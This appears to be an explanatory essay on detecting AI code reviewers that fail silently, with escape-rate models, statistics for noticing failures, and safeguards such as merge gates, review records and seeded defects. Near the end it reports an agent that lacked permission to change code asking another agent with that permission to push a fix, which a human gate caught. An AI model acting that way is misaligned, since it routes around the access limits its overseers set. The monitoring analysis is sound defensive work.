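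Two very different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same bad information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI checkers that approve or reject an agent's actions, such as changing who can access a system. In many test cases, the checkers' information was out of date. Adding a second checker with an independent source of information reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for a second checker that used a different model.

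The researchers used small models and deliberately made the information unreliable, and the benefit of a second source did not appear in a separate test on financial documents. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to code review, but the mechanism probably does, because two reviewers that read the same outdated security policy can both approve the login edit for the same wrong reason.

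An outage in shared infrastructure can stop several reviewers at once and leave every kind of fault unreviewed, whereas a shared blind spot lets through certain kinds of fault while the reviewers are running. The formula for joint misses also applies to outages. If two AI reviewers are each unavailable 1% of the time, independent outages would stop both only 0.01% of the time. If every outage comes from a provider they share, both are unavailable 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. A group of narrow reviewers, such as the one in Anthropic's product, offers little protection against this if they all run on the same service.

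Reviewers bought from different companies use different models, but they may all depend on GitHub to get the code. In November 2026, for example, a disruption at GitHub caused the problems with OpenAI's reviewer.

A change of settings can have a similarly wide effect. On 20 July 2026, GitHub released Code Quality, which also made Copilot review every pull request automatically when a team enabled it. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice. Less than three weeks later, GitHub (2026) announced that it had turned these reviews off in the repositories that already had them. This was a reasonable response, but a team that had started to rely on the reviews and missed the announcement could have kept merging without them.

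Using different providers for the AI author and the AI reviewer may reduce shared blind spots, but in a pipeline that fails open, it may also increase the number of unreviewed changes that merge during an outage. If they share a provider, an outage may stop both, so few new AI-written changes arrive while the reviewer is down, although changes already open can still merge. With different providers, the coding agent can keep producing changes at full speed while nothing reviews them.

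## How much protection does a silent failure cost, and how soon could it be noticed?

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a silent failure more than triples the number of vulnerabilities a team merges, from 4.5 to 15 in every 1,000 security-relevant changes. Most of the increase comes from losing the AI reviewer, and the rest from people checking less because they think it is running. If the reviewer normally comments on about half of all changes, ten in a row without a comment are strong evidence that it has stopped working. If it rarely comments, or still runs but works less well, the team may need hundreds or thousands of changes to notice.

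### Escapes in 1,000 changes

Suppose a team makes 1,000 security-relevant changes, and 20 of them contain one vulnerability each. The AI reviewer catches 70% of vulnerabilities. Human reviewers catch 40% when they work alone and 25% when they rely on the AI reviewer. The human and the AI miss vulnerabilities independently.

These inputs are illustrative. The 70% is close to the best model's recall on CRBugBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The 40% lies between the rates at which people found subtle and textbook flaws in the planted-flaw experiments. Nobody has measured the assumed fall from 40% to 25% in code review, but it is near the pessimistic end of the results from flight simulation, mammography and inspection.

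While the AI reviewer works, a vulnerability escapes only if both reviewers miss it:

$$20 \times 0.3 \times 0.75 = 4.5$$

People catch 40% of vulnerabilities in a known outage but only 25% in a silent failure, so the number that escape rises from 12 to 15. The last column of the table shows a team that merges half its changes, containing half its vulnerabilities, without human review.

| Situation | Escapes if a person reviews every change | Escapes if a person reviews half |
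|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer working | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Known outage | 12 | 16 |
| Silent failure | 15 | 17.5 |

For the first team, the silent failure adds 10.5 escapes. A known outage would have added 7.5, so the other 3 occur because the team doesn't know about the failure. The total of 12 escapes for a known outage is probably optimistic, because it assumes that people recover their full vigilance as soon as they hear about the outage, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether they do.

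For the second team, lower vigilance accounts for only 1.5 of the 12.25 added escapes, because fewer people are reviewing. But knowing about the failure would help this team more, because the team could send every change to a person until the AI reviewer returns, which would cut escapes from 17.5 to 12. Holding the changes until then would prevent most of the added escapes but delay those changes.

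The first team is still better off with an AI reviewer that sometimes fails silently than with none. Without one, 12 vulnerabilities would escape in every 1,000 changes. The reviewer would have to be silently broken for about 71% of changes before as many escaped on average with it. But if its recall were below 20%, more vulnerabilities would escape with the reviewer than without it, even when it was working, because people would check less.

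### When the drop in vigilance matters

Let $V$ be the number of vulnerabilities, $a$ the AI reviewer's recall, $h$ the human's recall when working alone and $r$ the human's recall when relying on the AI. A silent failure lets $Va(1-r)$ more vulnerabilities escape, $V(h-r)$ of them because the human is less vigilant when relying on the AI. The table keeps $a$ at 70% and varies $h$ and $r$.

| Human alone | Human relying on AI | AI working | Known outage | Silent failure | Share of added escapes due to lower vigilance |
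|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 3.7 | 12 | 12.4 | 5% |
| 20% | 12% | 5.3 | 16 | 17.6 | 13% |
| 40% | 25% | 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 29% |
| 65% | 40% | 3.6 | 7 | 12 | 60% |

Vigilance matters most for flaws that people are good at finding. The last row resembles a textbook SQL injection, where an attentive reviewer would prevent many of the escapes. The second row is closer to the login edit, where most reviewers wouldn't notice the missing security check even when working alone. An outage notice prevents fewer than two escapes in that row, so the team would do better to hold such changes until the AI reviewer is back.

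In every row, the silent failure multiplies escapes by the same factor, $1/(1-a)$, or about 3.3. People rely on the AI reviewer equally whether it is working or silently broken, so their recall cancels out. The factor rises with the AI reviewer's recall, $a$. A silent failure doubles escapes if that recall is 50%, which may be more realistic on a large private codebase, and multiplies them by ten if it is 90%.

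### What shared blind spots change

If people and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, more escape while both are working, but the number that escape during a silent failure is still 15. The team therefore loses less protection in the failure, because it had less to begin with.

When the AI is working in the main example, overlap between its misses and those of human reviewers can raise escapes from 4.5 to at most 6. They reach 6 only if the reviewers miss everything the AI misses. On CRBugBench, the best model was about 1.75 times as likely to miss a bug if human reviewers had missed it too. The same ratio would give about 5 escapes in the example. The benchmark included bugs of all kinds, so the overlap for vulnerabilities could differ.

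An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws in the code-writing AI's own work by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A result of 1 means the two AIs fail independently. If the result were 1.5, the reviewer in the example would miss 45% of the flaws instead of 30%, and 6.75 would escape while it was working. A silent failure would then let another 8.25 escape.

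### How long a silence has to last

An error message lets users see a failure without having to infer it from missing comments. On 4 June 2026, 81.6% of Copilot's code reviews failed after an incompatible software update (GitHub, 2026). Users saw an error, and GitHub fixed the problem in 85 minutes, after about 36,800 requests had failed.

Copilot normally leaves no comments in 29% of reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. If the failed requests had instead looked like clean reviews, that share would have jumped to about 87% during the incident. GitHub handles hundreds of requests a minute, so it could have seen the change within minutes if it had been watching the figure. A developer with one pull request that afternoon would have had no reason to suspect a failure.

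If a working reviewer comments on a share $p$ of changes, the chance that it leaves $n$ in a row without a comment is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a working reviewer comments on 54% of pull requests, the rate at Anthropic, the chance of ten in a row without a comment is about 0.04%. But Anthropic reports that its reviewer has findings on only 31% of pull requests under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000 lines. Ten small changes in a row without a comment are therefore much weaker evidence that the reviewer has failed.

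| Share of changes that normally get comments | Chance of ten in a row without any | Changes needed before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (Copilot) | 0.0004% | 3 |
| 54% (Anthropic, all changes) | 0.04% | 4 |
| 31% (Anthropic, small changes) | 2.4% | 9 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The last row agrees with the "rule of three", a shortcut from medical statistics. The statistician Hanley stated in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, that if none of $n$ patients has had an event, the event's true rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$. A later article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the rule to surgeons so that they don't assume a technique is safe because nobody has been harmed yet. With no findings in 300 changes, a team can just about rule out a normal finding rate of 1%.

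A reviewer that flags 1% of changes is realistic if only serious security findings count. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the security component of Cloudflare's in-house AI reviewer produced 484 critical findings across 48,095 proposed changes in 30 days. At most about 1% of changes had a critical finding, and probably fewer, because the reviewer repeats unfixed findings when it reviews a change again.

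The whole company makes 299 changes in less than five hours. But its changes are spread across 5,169 repositories, which average about nine changes a month each. If the reviewer stopped working in one typical repository, perhaps because of a wrong setting, that repository would take more than two and a half years to reach 299 changes.

A run of silence that a working reviewer would have only a 5% chance of producing is still too weak as evidence to justify an alarm each time. A working reviewer that comments on 54% of changes will leave four in a row without a comment about once every 40 changes, and ten in a row about once every 4,400. The strength of the case for a failure also depends on how likely one was beforehand. If the team initially put the chance that the reviewer was broken at 1%, four changes without a comment raise it to about 18%, and ten raise it to 96%. These figures assume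 that each change is an independent test, which isn't true when a developer submits a batch of nearly identical documentation edits.

### Why a weaker reviewer takes longer to notice

A reviewer that has become worse still posts comments, so a long silence may never occur. In the main example, a fall in recall from 70% to 50% adds 3 escapes per 1,000 changes. At most 4 changes per 1,000 lose their comment, so a comment rate of 54% falls to 53.6% at the lowest. The team would need about 96,000 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

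The team could notice a partial failure much sooner by counting only correct security findings. Their rate would fall from 1.4% to 1% of changes, and the team could detect the drop after about 4,800 changes, when about 14 extra vulnerabilities would have escaped. If the reviewer stopped completely, the team could become suspicious after 213 changes without a security finding, when only about two extra vulnerabilities would have escaped. A partial failure could therefore let more extra vulnerabilities through before anyone noticed it.

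Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning, the second had a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to write less. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems. Anthropic reversed the last change on 20 April, after broader tests showed a 3% drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes an earlier decline that also looked like normal variation at first.

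Some reviewers switch to a weaker model by design. When a model is overloaded, Cloudflare's reviewer falls back to the previous generation, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. This is still better than no review.

Small, lasting declines are easier to detect if a team adds up the evidence over time. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a chart that accumulated evidence from escalator maintenance records gave a clear alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart that tested each observation separately never detected the change. For rare events such as critical security findings, common charts can also raise too many false alarms or miss real shifts. *Control chart for geometrically distributed data based on Bayesian fast double bootstrap* describes an alternative for such events, the g-chart.

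Part of the difficulty is that this week's changes differ from last week's, so a fall in findings may just mean better code. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, avoid this by running the old and new versions of a model on the same examples and counting only those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the new version is no worse, each such difference is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of detecting a real decline is approximately:

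$$1 - \Phi\left(t_\alpha - \delta\sqrt{N/p_d}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the fall in accuracy and $p_d$ is the share of examples on which the versions differ. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $t_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. If two versions of a reviewer differed on 30% of known vulnerabilities, about 50 examples would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 70% to 50%. The same chance would require 4,800 ordinary changes. Kübler and colleagues tested the method on compressed language models, not code reviewers, and it detected declines as small as 0.3%.

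A team that relies on somebody else's model can also check whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that detects very small updates by repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of one) and comparing the probabilities the model assigns each time. The test is cheap to run, but it can't show whether the new model is worse at finding vulnerabilities.

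### Why past approvals must be reopened

Repairing the reviewer protects only later changes. In the main example, the 15 vulnerabilities that escaped during the silent failure are still in the code after the repair. A change approved in that period has about a 1.5% chance of containing a vulnerability, compared with under 0.5% for a change approved while the reviewer was working.

If the team sends all 1,000 changes through the repaired reviewer, the reviewer should find 70% of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 10.5, which is the number the silent failure added. This would cost about $1,200 at Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review, or $15,000 to $25,000 at Anthropic's prices, plus the time people spend checking the findings. If a vulnerability causes $10,000 of damage, as in an earlier example, either price is probably worth paying.

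Rerunning reviews can find bugs that earlier reviews missed. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning had passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later ran its code reviewer on the old pull requests, with access to the other repositories it needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

US federal regulations (eCFR) similarly require a medical laboratory whose control test fails to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. Under *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration*, guidance from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, NATA, a laboratory that finds its equipment outside specification should withdraw the reports issued since the last calibration if the error would change the results.

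For a reviewer that has stopped completely, the last acceptable run is the one that produced its last genuine finding. If it normally comments on 54% of changes, it will have reviewed only about one more change, on average, between that finding and the failure. If it comments on 1%, the average is 99, so the team will recheck many changes unnecessarily unless other records show when the failure began. A reviewer that has become weaker still produces findings, so a recent finding is little evidence that it was working properly. The team has to recheck changes made since the reviewer last performed acceptably on known faults.

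Software projects have reopened old approvals before. The Linux kernel project did so after losing trust in some contributors, whereas a silent failure would make the review itself untrustworthy. After University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted faulty changes to the kernel, its Technical Advisory Board reviewed all their known earlier contributions that the project had accepted (LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes the board's report). The board had to recheck 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers helped with the reviews and fixes, and that the project reverted 37 changes.

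A second review can't undo harm already done. If the login edit was merged during the failure, removing it stops a thief from reusing an old token, but the team still has to search its login records for anyone who got in that way while the edit was live.

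## Which safeguards reveal a reviewer that has stopped working?

No single safeguard reveals every kind of silent failure. Blocking a merge until a review arrives exposes a reviewer that crashed, but not one that read an empty folder and reported no problems. Planting known flaws can expose more kinds of failure if they take the same route through the pipeline as ordinary changes. Anthropic, Cloudflare and OpenAI have described how they review code with AI, but they have published much less about what they do when a review is missing.

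Nobody seems to have compared these safeguards by deliberately breaking an AI reviewer, so the answers in the table are inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Reviewer crashed or never started | A setting exempts some changes | Reviewer read the wrong input | Reviewer got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold changes that have no verdict | Yes | Not if the exemption counts as a pass | No | No |
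| Record of what the reviewer read | Yes, if something checks for it | Only if compared with all merges | Yes | Only if the model or instructions changed |
| Independent count of merged changes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alarm on the comment rate | After a run of changes | Only if the figures include those changes | Usually | Slowly |
| Seeded defects | Yes | Only if a seed falls under the exemption | Yes | Yes, with enough seeds |
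| Human sample of approvals | Yes, if people check the record | Yes, if drawn from all merges | Yes, if people check the record | Slowly |

Human approval of high-risk code isn't in the table because it limits the damage from a failure but seldom reveals one.

### Holding a change until a verdict arrives

To fail closed, a pipeline has to hold any change that has no review. Teams that use Anthropic's commercial reviewer can do this with their own gate, a short program that reads the reviewer's count of findings and decides whether a change may merge. A safe gate would work like this:

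1. Look up the review of the exact commit that is about to merge.
2. If that commit has no review, hold the change.
3. If the review's title reports a failure or a timeout, or the counts are missing, hold the change.
4. If there are any important findings, hold the change.
5. Otherwise, let it merge.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a carelessly written script can treat a missing count as zero. A gate can also pass a merge because it has nothing to check. According to *2.7.0*, a release note for a merge gate published on GitLab, an empty or misspelled list of checks used to produce a green result. The gate now blocks a merge if it evaluated no required checks.

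In August 2026, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, described the company's pipeline in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton says Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Several AI reviewers with narrow tasks read each pull request, and the testing stage has a hard review gate. Clinton doesn't say whether a change can pass that gate when one of its reviews is missing.

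*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that, on the team that builds Claude Code, an open finding from either the code review or the security review blocks the merge. This rule works only if another requires the reviews to exist, because a reviewer that never ran leaves no open findings.

Trębacz and colleagues don't say how OpenAI confirms that its AI reviewer has read every internal pull request, or whether a change can merge without a review.

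Cloudflare has published more about how its system handles failures. The system limits most specialist reviewers to five minutes each and the whole group to 25 minutes. It stops a reviewer that produces no output for 60 seconds, and retries if the model's answer was cut off at the length limit. When a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one and tests the original with a single request two minutes later. Staff can also turn off a whole model provider, and reviews in progress switch to another within five seconds.

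These measures make missing reviews rarer, but the system can run out of fallback models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has no older model to replace it. If the provider rejects the system's login, the system doesn't switch models, since another model wouldn't fix the problem. Cloudflare doesn't say what its merge gate does in these cases, or whether the system can approve a change after the security specialist has timed out. It does say that engineers have an emergency override for provider outages, which suggests that an outage can hold up a merge.

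### Would developers just bypass the check?

Trębacz and colleagues warn that people bypass safeguards that are slow, noisy or cumbersome. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that avoided most blocking checks while building a product of about a million lines of code, all written by AI agents. The team started with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Human review was optional, and agents often merged their own changes.

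This makes sense for a bug that somebody soon notices and fixes, but it is a poor argument for merging the login edit without review, because a later correction can't recover data that a thief has already copied. Lopopolo's product was also an internal beta, and Lopopolo says the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

The objection applies more to blocking changes because of a reviewer's findings than to blocking them because a review is missing. False alarms can hold up good work every day, while a missing review holds it up only when something has broken. Of the two Copilot outages described earlier, one lasted a little over three hours and the other 85 minutes. If a team had blocked only changes to its login and payment code during those outages, most of its work could have continued.

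An official override also gives people a better option than disabling the check. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval, such as for an urgent fix. The system checks for this comment before the review starts and records it. Engineers used the override 288 times in a month, on 0.6% of changes. This shows that a blocking AI reviewer can operate across a large company without constant overrides, although Cloudflare's reviewer leans towards approval, which gives people less reason to override it. A team could also review each overridden change once the reviewer is working again.

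Cloudflare also introduces new rules gradually. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann explains that the reviewer can comment on violations once the company approves a rule, but can't block a merge over them until someone takes the separate step of marking the rule "enforced". Of almost 230,000 violations flagged, nearly 16,000 (about 7%) led the reviewer to withhold approval. A team could introduce a missing-review rule the same way, first counting how many changes it would have held.

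Engineers at Cloudflare still complained about the wait for reviews, which usually take a couple of minutes, so the company let them run the reviewer on their own computers. It also provides linters, a type of static analyser, for rules that a simple program can check. Linters report problems in milliseconds, and because they don't need a language model, they can keep running when the model provider is down.

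### A record of what the reviewer read

A gate that only checks for a verdict can't tell whether the reviewer read the right code. For that, each review needs a record containing at least:

- the exact commit
- the files the reviewer opened, and those the system left out
- the version of the instructions it received
- the model that actually answered
- whether the review finished normally

The software that runs the reviewer should write this record, because a language model's own account of what it read may be wrong. The software can also sign the record cryptographically so that the gate can detect forgery or alteration, which matters when coding agents can write to the same systems as the reviewer. A signature shows where the record came from, but a useless review by a broken reviewer can still have a validly signed record.

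Cloudflare's system shows why the list needs this much detail. It can switch models during an outage, so the configured model may not be the one that reviewed the code. It removes some files before review, such as lists of software dependencies and most machine-generated code. If it can't fetch an instruction template, it continues the review without one. These are sensible choices for keeping reviews running, but someone who sees only an approval can't tell whether any of this happened.

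Anthropic logs every automated approval along with the signals and reasoning behind it, according to Clinton. The logs go to a system that collects security events and raises alerts, so staff can trace who or what made a decision. Clinton doesn't mention signatures or a list of the files each reviewer read.

Storing such records should cost little compared with the reviews themselves. Deciding what counts as a complete review is harder, because a good reviewer doesn't need to open every file. A simple starting rule is that the reviewer must open every changed file on a list of security-sensitive paths. If the team from an earlier example moved its login code to a folder that its reviewer skipped, the record would fail this rule on the first change, as long as the list included the new folder.

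A record of the review can't show that the reviewer understood the code. On CRBugBench, leading models nearly always opened the faulty file but often missed the bug in it.

### Logs that stay on when the check is off

Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing for eleven months before anyone noticed, probably in part because one setting turned off both the filters and their log. A team can avoid this in code review by making sure that a setting that skips reviews can't also turn off the record of skipped reviews.

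The most reliable safeguard is to compare the list of merged changes from the code host, such as GitHub, with the list of completed reviews. Every merged change should have either a review of its final commit or a recorded reason for not having one. This comparison doesn't depend on the reviewer detecting its own failure. It would also catch an exempt account whose changes had disappeared from the reviewer's dashboard.

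A reviewer's own usage figures are a weaker substitute. Cloudflare sends its figures to a separate tracking service, but gives up on a report after two seconds and discards reports if more than 50 are waiting. These limits keep a tracking fault from delaying a merge, but they also mean that a missing report could come from a missing review or a busy tracking service. Somebody has to look up the change itself to find out which.

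Comparing the two lists once a day requires only a short script and no additional AI reviews, but people still have to investigate the gaps. If harmless exemptions fill the report every morning, people will stop reading it, so the team should record these exemptions in advance and have the script list only the other gaps.

### Alarms on comment rates

A reviewer that runs but reads nothing may still produce a record that looks valid, especially if the record isn't detailed enough. A sudden drop in comments can reveal the problem. Clinton says Anthropic closely monitors a dashboard of key figures from all its security processes, but doesn't list the figures or say what would trigger an alarm.

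Clinton repeats a figure Anthropic had published five months earlier, that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewers find. An alarm needs a current rate, preferably one for each kind of change.

The share of changes a reviewer comments on can vary with the mix of changes, even when the reviewer is working normally. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its cloud coding agent, according to Trębacz and colleagues. If a team's overall rate is higher than that, a shift towards AI-written changes could lower it without any failure. Comparing small AI-written changes only with other small AI-written changes would avoid some of these false alarms.

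A team with several specialist reviewers should also monitor each one separately. Cloudflare's security reviewer produced 11,985 of the system's 159,103 findings in 30 days. If it had stopped working, total findings would have fallen by only about 7.5%, which could look like an ordinary quiet week, but its own count would have fallen from about 17 an hour to zero.

Satisfaction ratings do not reveal when a reviewer has stopped working. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, and OpenAI reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive. Both percentages could stay the same if the reviewers stopped commenting, because people would have nothing new to rate.

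People can also mistake a working reviewer for a broken one. Cloudflare's engineers often cancelled reviews because the model thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. The company added a message every 30 seconds saying that the model was still thinking, which almost entirely solved the problem. Such messages are easy to add and can show that a review is still in progress, but they don't measure its quality.

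### Seeded defects

A seeded defect tests whether the reviewer can still find a flaw. The team opens a pull request containing a known vulnerability, checks whether the reviewer reports it, and closes the pull request without merging it. Unlike the comment rate, the result doesn't depend on how many flaws are in that week's code.

A seed has to go through the same review process as any other code change. A script that sends the code straight to the language model tests whether the model works but misses a broken trigger, a skipped job or an excluded folder. Seeds should therefore come from ordinary accounts, including automated ones, and change files in the folders that matter most. The gate also needs a separate rule that stops seeds from merging, even if every reviewer approves them.

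Some seeds should be easy. If the reviewer has caught a particular SQL injection every time for months, a single miss is worth investigating. With harder seeds that it catches 70% of the time, a working reviewer would miss three in a row only about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Easy seeds are best for detecting a complete stop, but a somewhat weaker model might still catch them all. Detecting that decline requires harder seeds and more of them, about 50 in the earlier example of recall falling from 70% to 50%.

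Running three seeds a day would cost $45 to $75 at the price of Anthropic's commercial reviewer, or about $16,000 to $27,000 a year. At Cloudflare's average of $1.68 for a full review, it would cost about $1,800 a year. Somebody also has to keep writing new seeds, since a team might otherwise tune its reviewer to the old ones.

Clinton says that Anthropic's security team tests its new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them. New reviewers also go through a trial period, called "shadow mode", in which a person has to approve their comments. Clinton doesn't say how many of the planted changes the reviewers caught, how long the trials last, or whether the team repeats them when the underlying model changes. A trial shows only that a reviewer worked at the start, so a team needs later tests to find out if it has stopped working.

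### What airports have learned from false threats

Airports use the same idea to test people. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener's hit rate is the share of these false threats that the screener finds. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

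The hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%, but this probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the false-threat images, and after weighting, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody trying to hide it would put it. Images looked unrealistic much more often when the software added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than when it put one inside a bag (8%).

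Flaws planted to test a reviewer can be too easy to spot, such as an SQL injection in a new file with no other purpose. A better test would use a flaw that a past reviewer missed, rewritten to fit the current code and placed in an otherwise useful change.

Unrealistic tests can still be useful for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners who find more fake threats also do better on a certification test. Likewise, a reviewer's 90% score on seeded vulnerabilities isn't a measure of its recall on real ones, but a sudden fall from 90% to 40% would be a clear warning.

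A testing programme can also fail without anyone noticing. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the national database of false-threat results was incomplete for every year it examined. Some airports had not submitted their results as required, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. GAO recommended that airports submit results by hand when automatic uploading wasn't available. It also reported that officials did not systematically analyse screeners' test results for national trends. A seeding script can also crash, so a team should treat a day without seed results as a failed test.

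### Seeds can also keep people alert

Planted targets may help human reviewers as well as test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Mixing in trials with a planted T, or adding a short block in which half the trials had one, made students better at finding the ordinary Ts. Students got feedback on the added trials in both cases, and false alarms stayed rare.

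In a later experiment, 32 people searched for either a T or an O. Planted targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, rather than searching more of the display. The researchers attribute the benefit to people expecting targets more often, not to the feedback alone.

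The benefit didn't extend to targets that were never planted. When every planted target was one letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. If this carries over to code, planting only SQL injections wouldn't help reviewers notice a token with no expiry date. A team would also have to plant code with missing security checks.

Finding letters is much simpler than understanding a program, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown. Planted flaws also take up developers' time when the reviewers are people. Developers should know that the team plants flaws, even if they don't know where. University of Minnesota researchers submitted faulty changes to the Linux kernel without first getting the maintainers' agreement.

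### Sampling approvals after the merge

Anthropic has people review a sample of its automated approvals, weighted towards riskier code. Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is or how often it reveals a problem.

Having people reread a sample of merged changes is a slow way to discover that an AI reviewer has stopped working. In the earlier example, 2% of changes contained a vulnerability and an unaided person found 40% of them. If the AI reviewer had stopped and nobody else had read the changes, people would have to reread about 370 to have a 95% chance of finding even one vulnerability. With a 5% sample, the team would have merged about 7,500 changes by then. Finding one vulnerability wouldn't prove that the reviewer had stopped, because a working reviewer also misses some.

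Checking the review record is much faster. A person who opens the record for a sampled change can see right away that the reviewer never ran, or that it read no files. With a 5% sample, the team would on average discover a complete stop after about 20 changes. The sample should come from all merged changes, because a sample of logged approvals would leave out changes missing from the log.

If a careful reading costs $60, as in an earlier example, a 5% sample costs $3,000 for every 1,000 changes. Checking only the records would cost far less, and a script could do most of it.

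A second AI model can recheck more approvals than people can. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, searched the logs of one developer's projects and found 51 occasions when a different model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. On 29 of them (57%), the second model found a serious bug. These were not a random sample, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Claude misses serious bugs. But it suggests rechecking can catch many bugs that a first review missed, and a team that rechecked regularly could watch for a sudden rise in disagreements. Rechecking works best if the second model runs on a different provider's service, because one outage is then less likely to stop both.

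### Human approval for high-risk code

If a person must also approve changes, at least one other reviewer should see a dangerous change when the AI reviewer fails. But that person may miss the flaw, as the planted-flaw experiments showed.

Still, a human gate can stop actions that a pipeline's designers didn't foresee. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that did have permission and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Anthropic now limits agents by what they can access, including which other agents they can reach, instead of relying on their instructions.

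Anthropic requires strict human approval for some entire codebases. On the Claude Code team, a classifier's estimate of each change's risk determines whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals, but changes to some paths always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. As at the company with the productivity target, a low revert rate provides little evidence about vulnerabilities.

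Other companies can now automate approvals in a similar way. In March 2026, Anthropic said its commercial reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, which can review changes, fix them and approve them according to a team's policy. If a policy lets AI approve a change alone, a silent failure leaves that change with no working reviewer.

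A system can also misjudge which changes are risky. Cloudflare's system, which uses risk to decide how many AI reviewers a change gets, puts changes of up to ten lines in its lowest tier unless they touch a file whose path sounds security-related. The four-line login edit would get a full review, including a security specialist, in a folder called `auth`, but only one general reviewer and a coordinator in a folder called `mobile`. A team should therefore list its sensitive files by what they do rather than by name. It should also let a risk classifier add human approvals for those files but never remove any.
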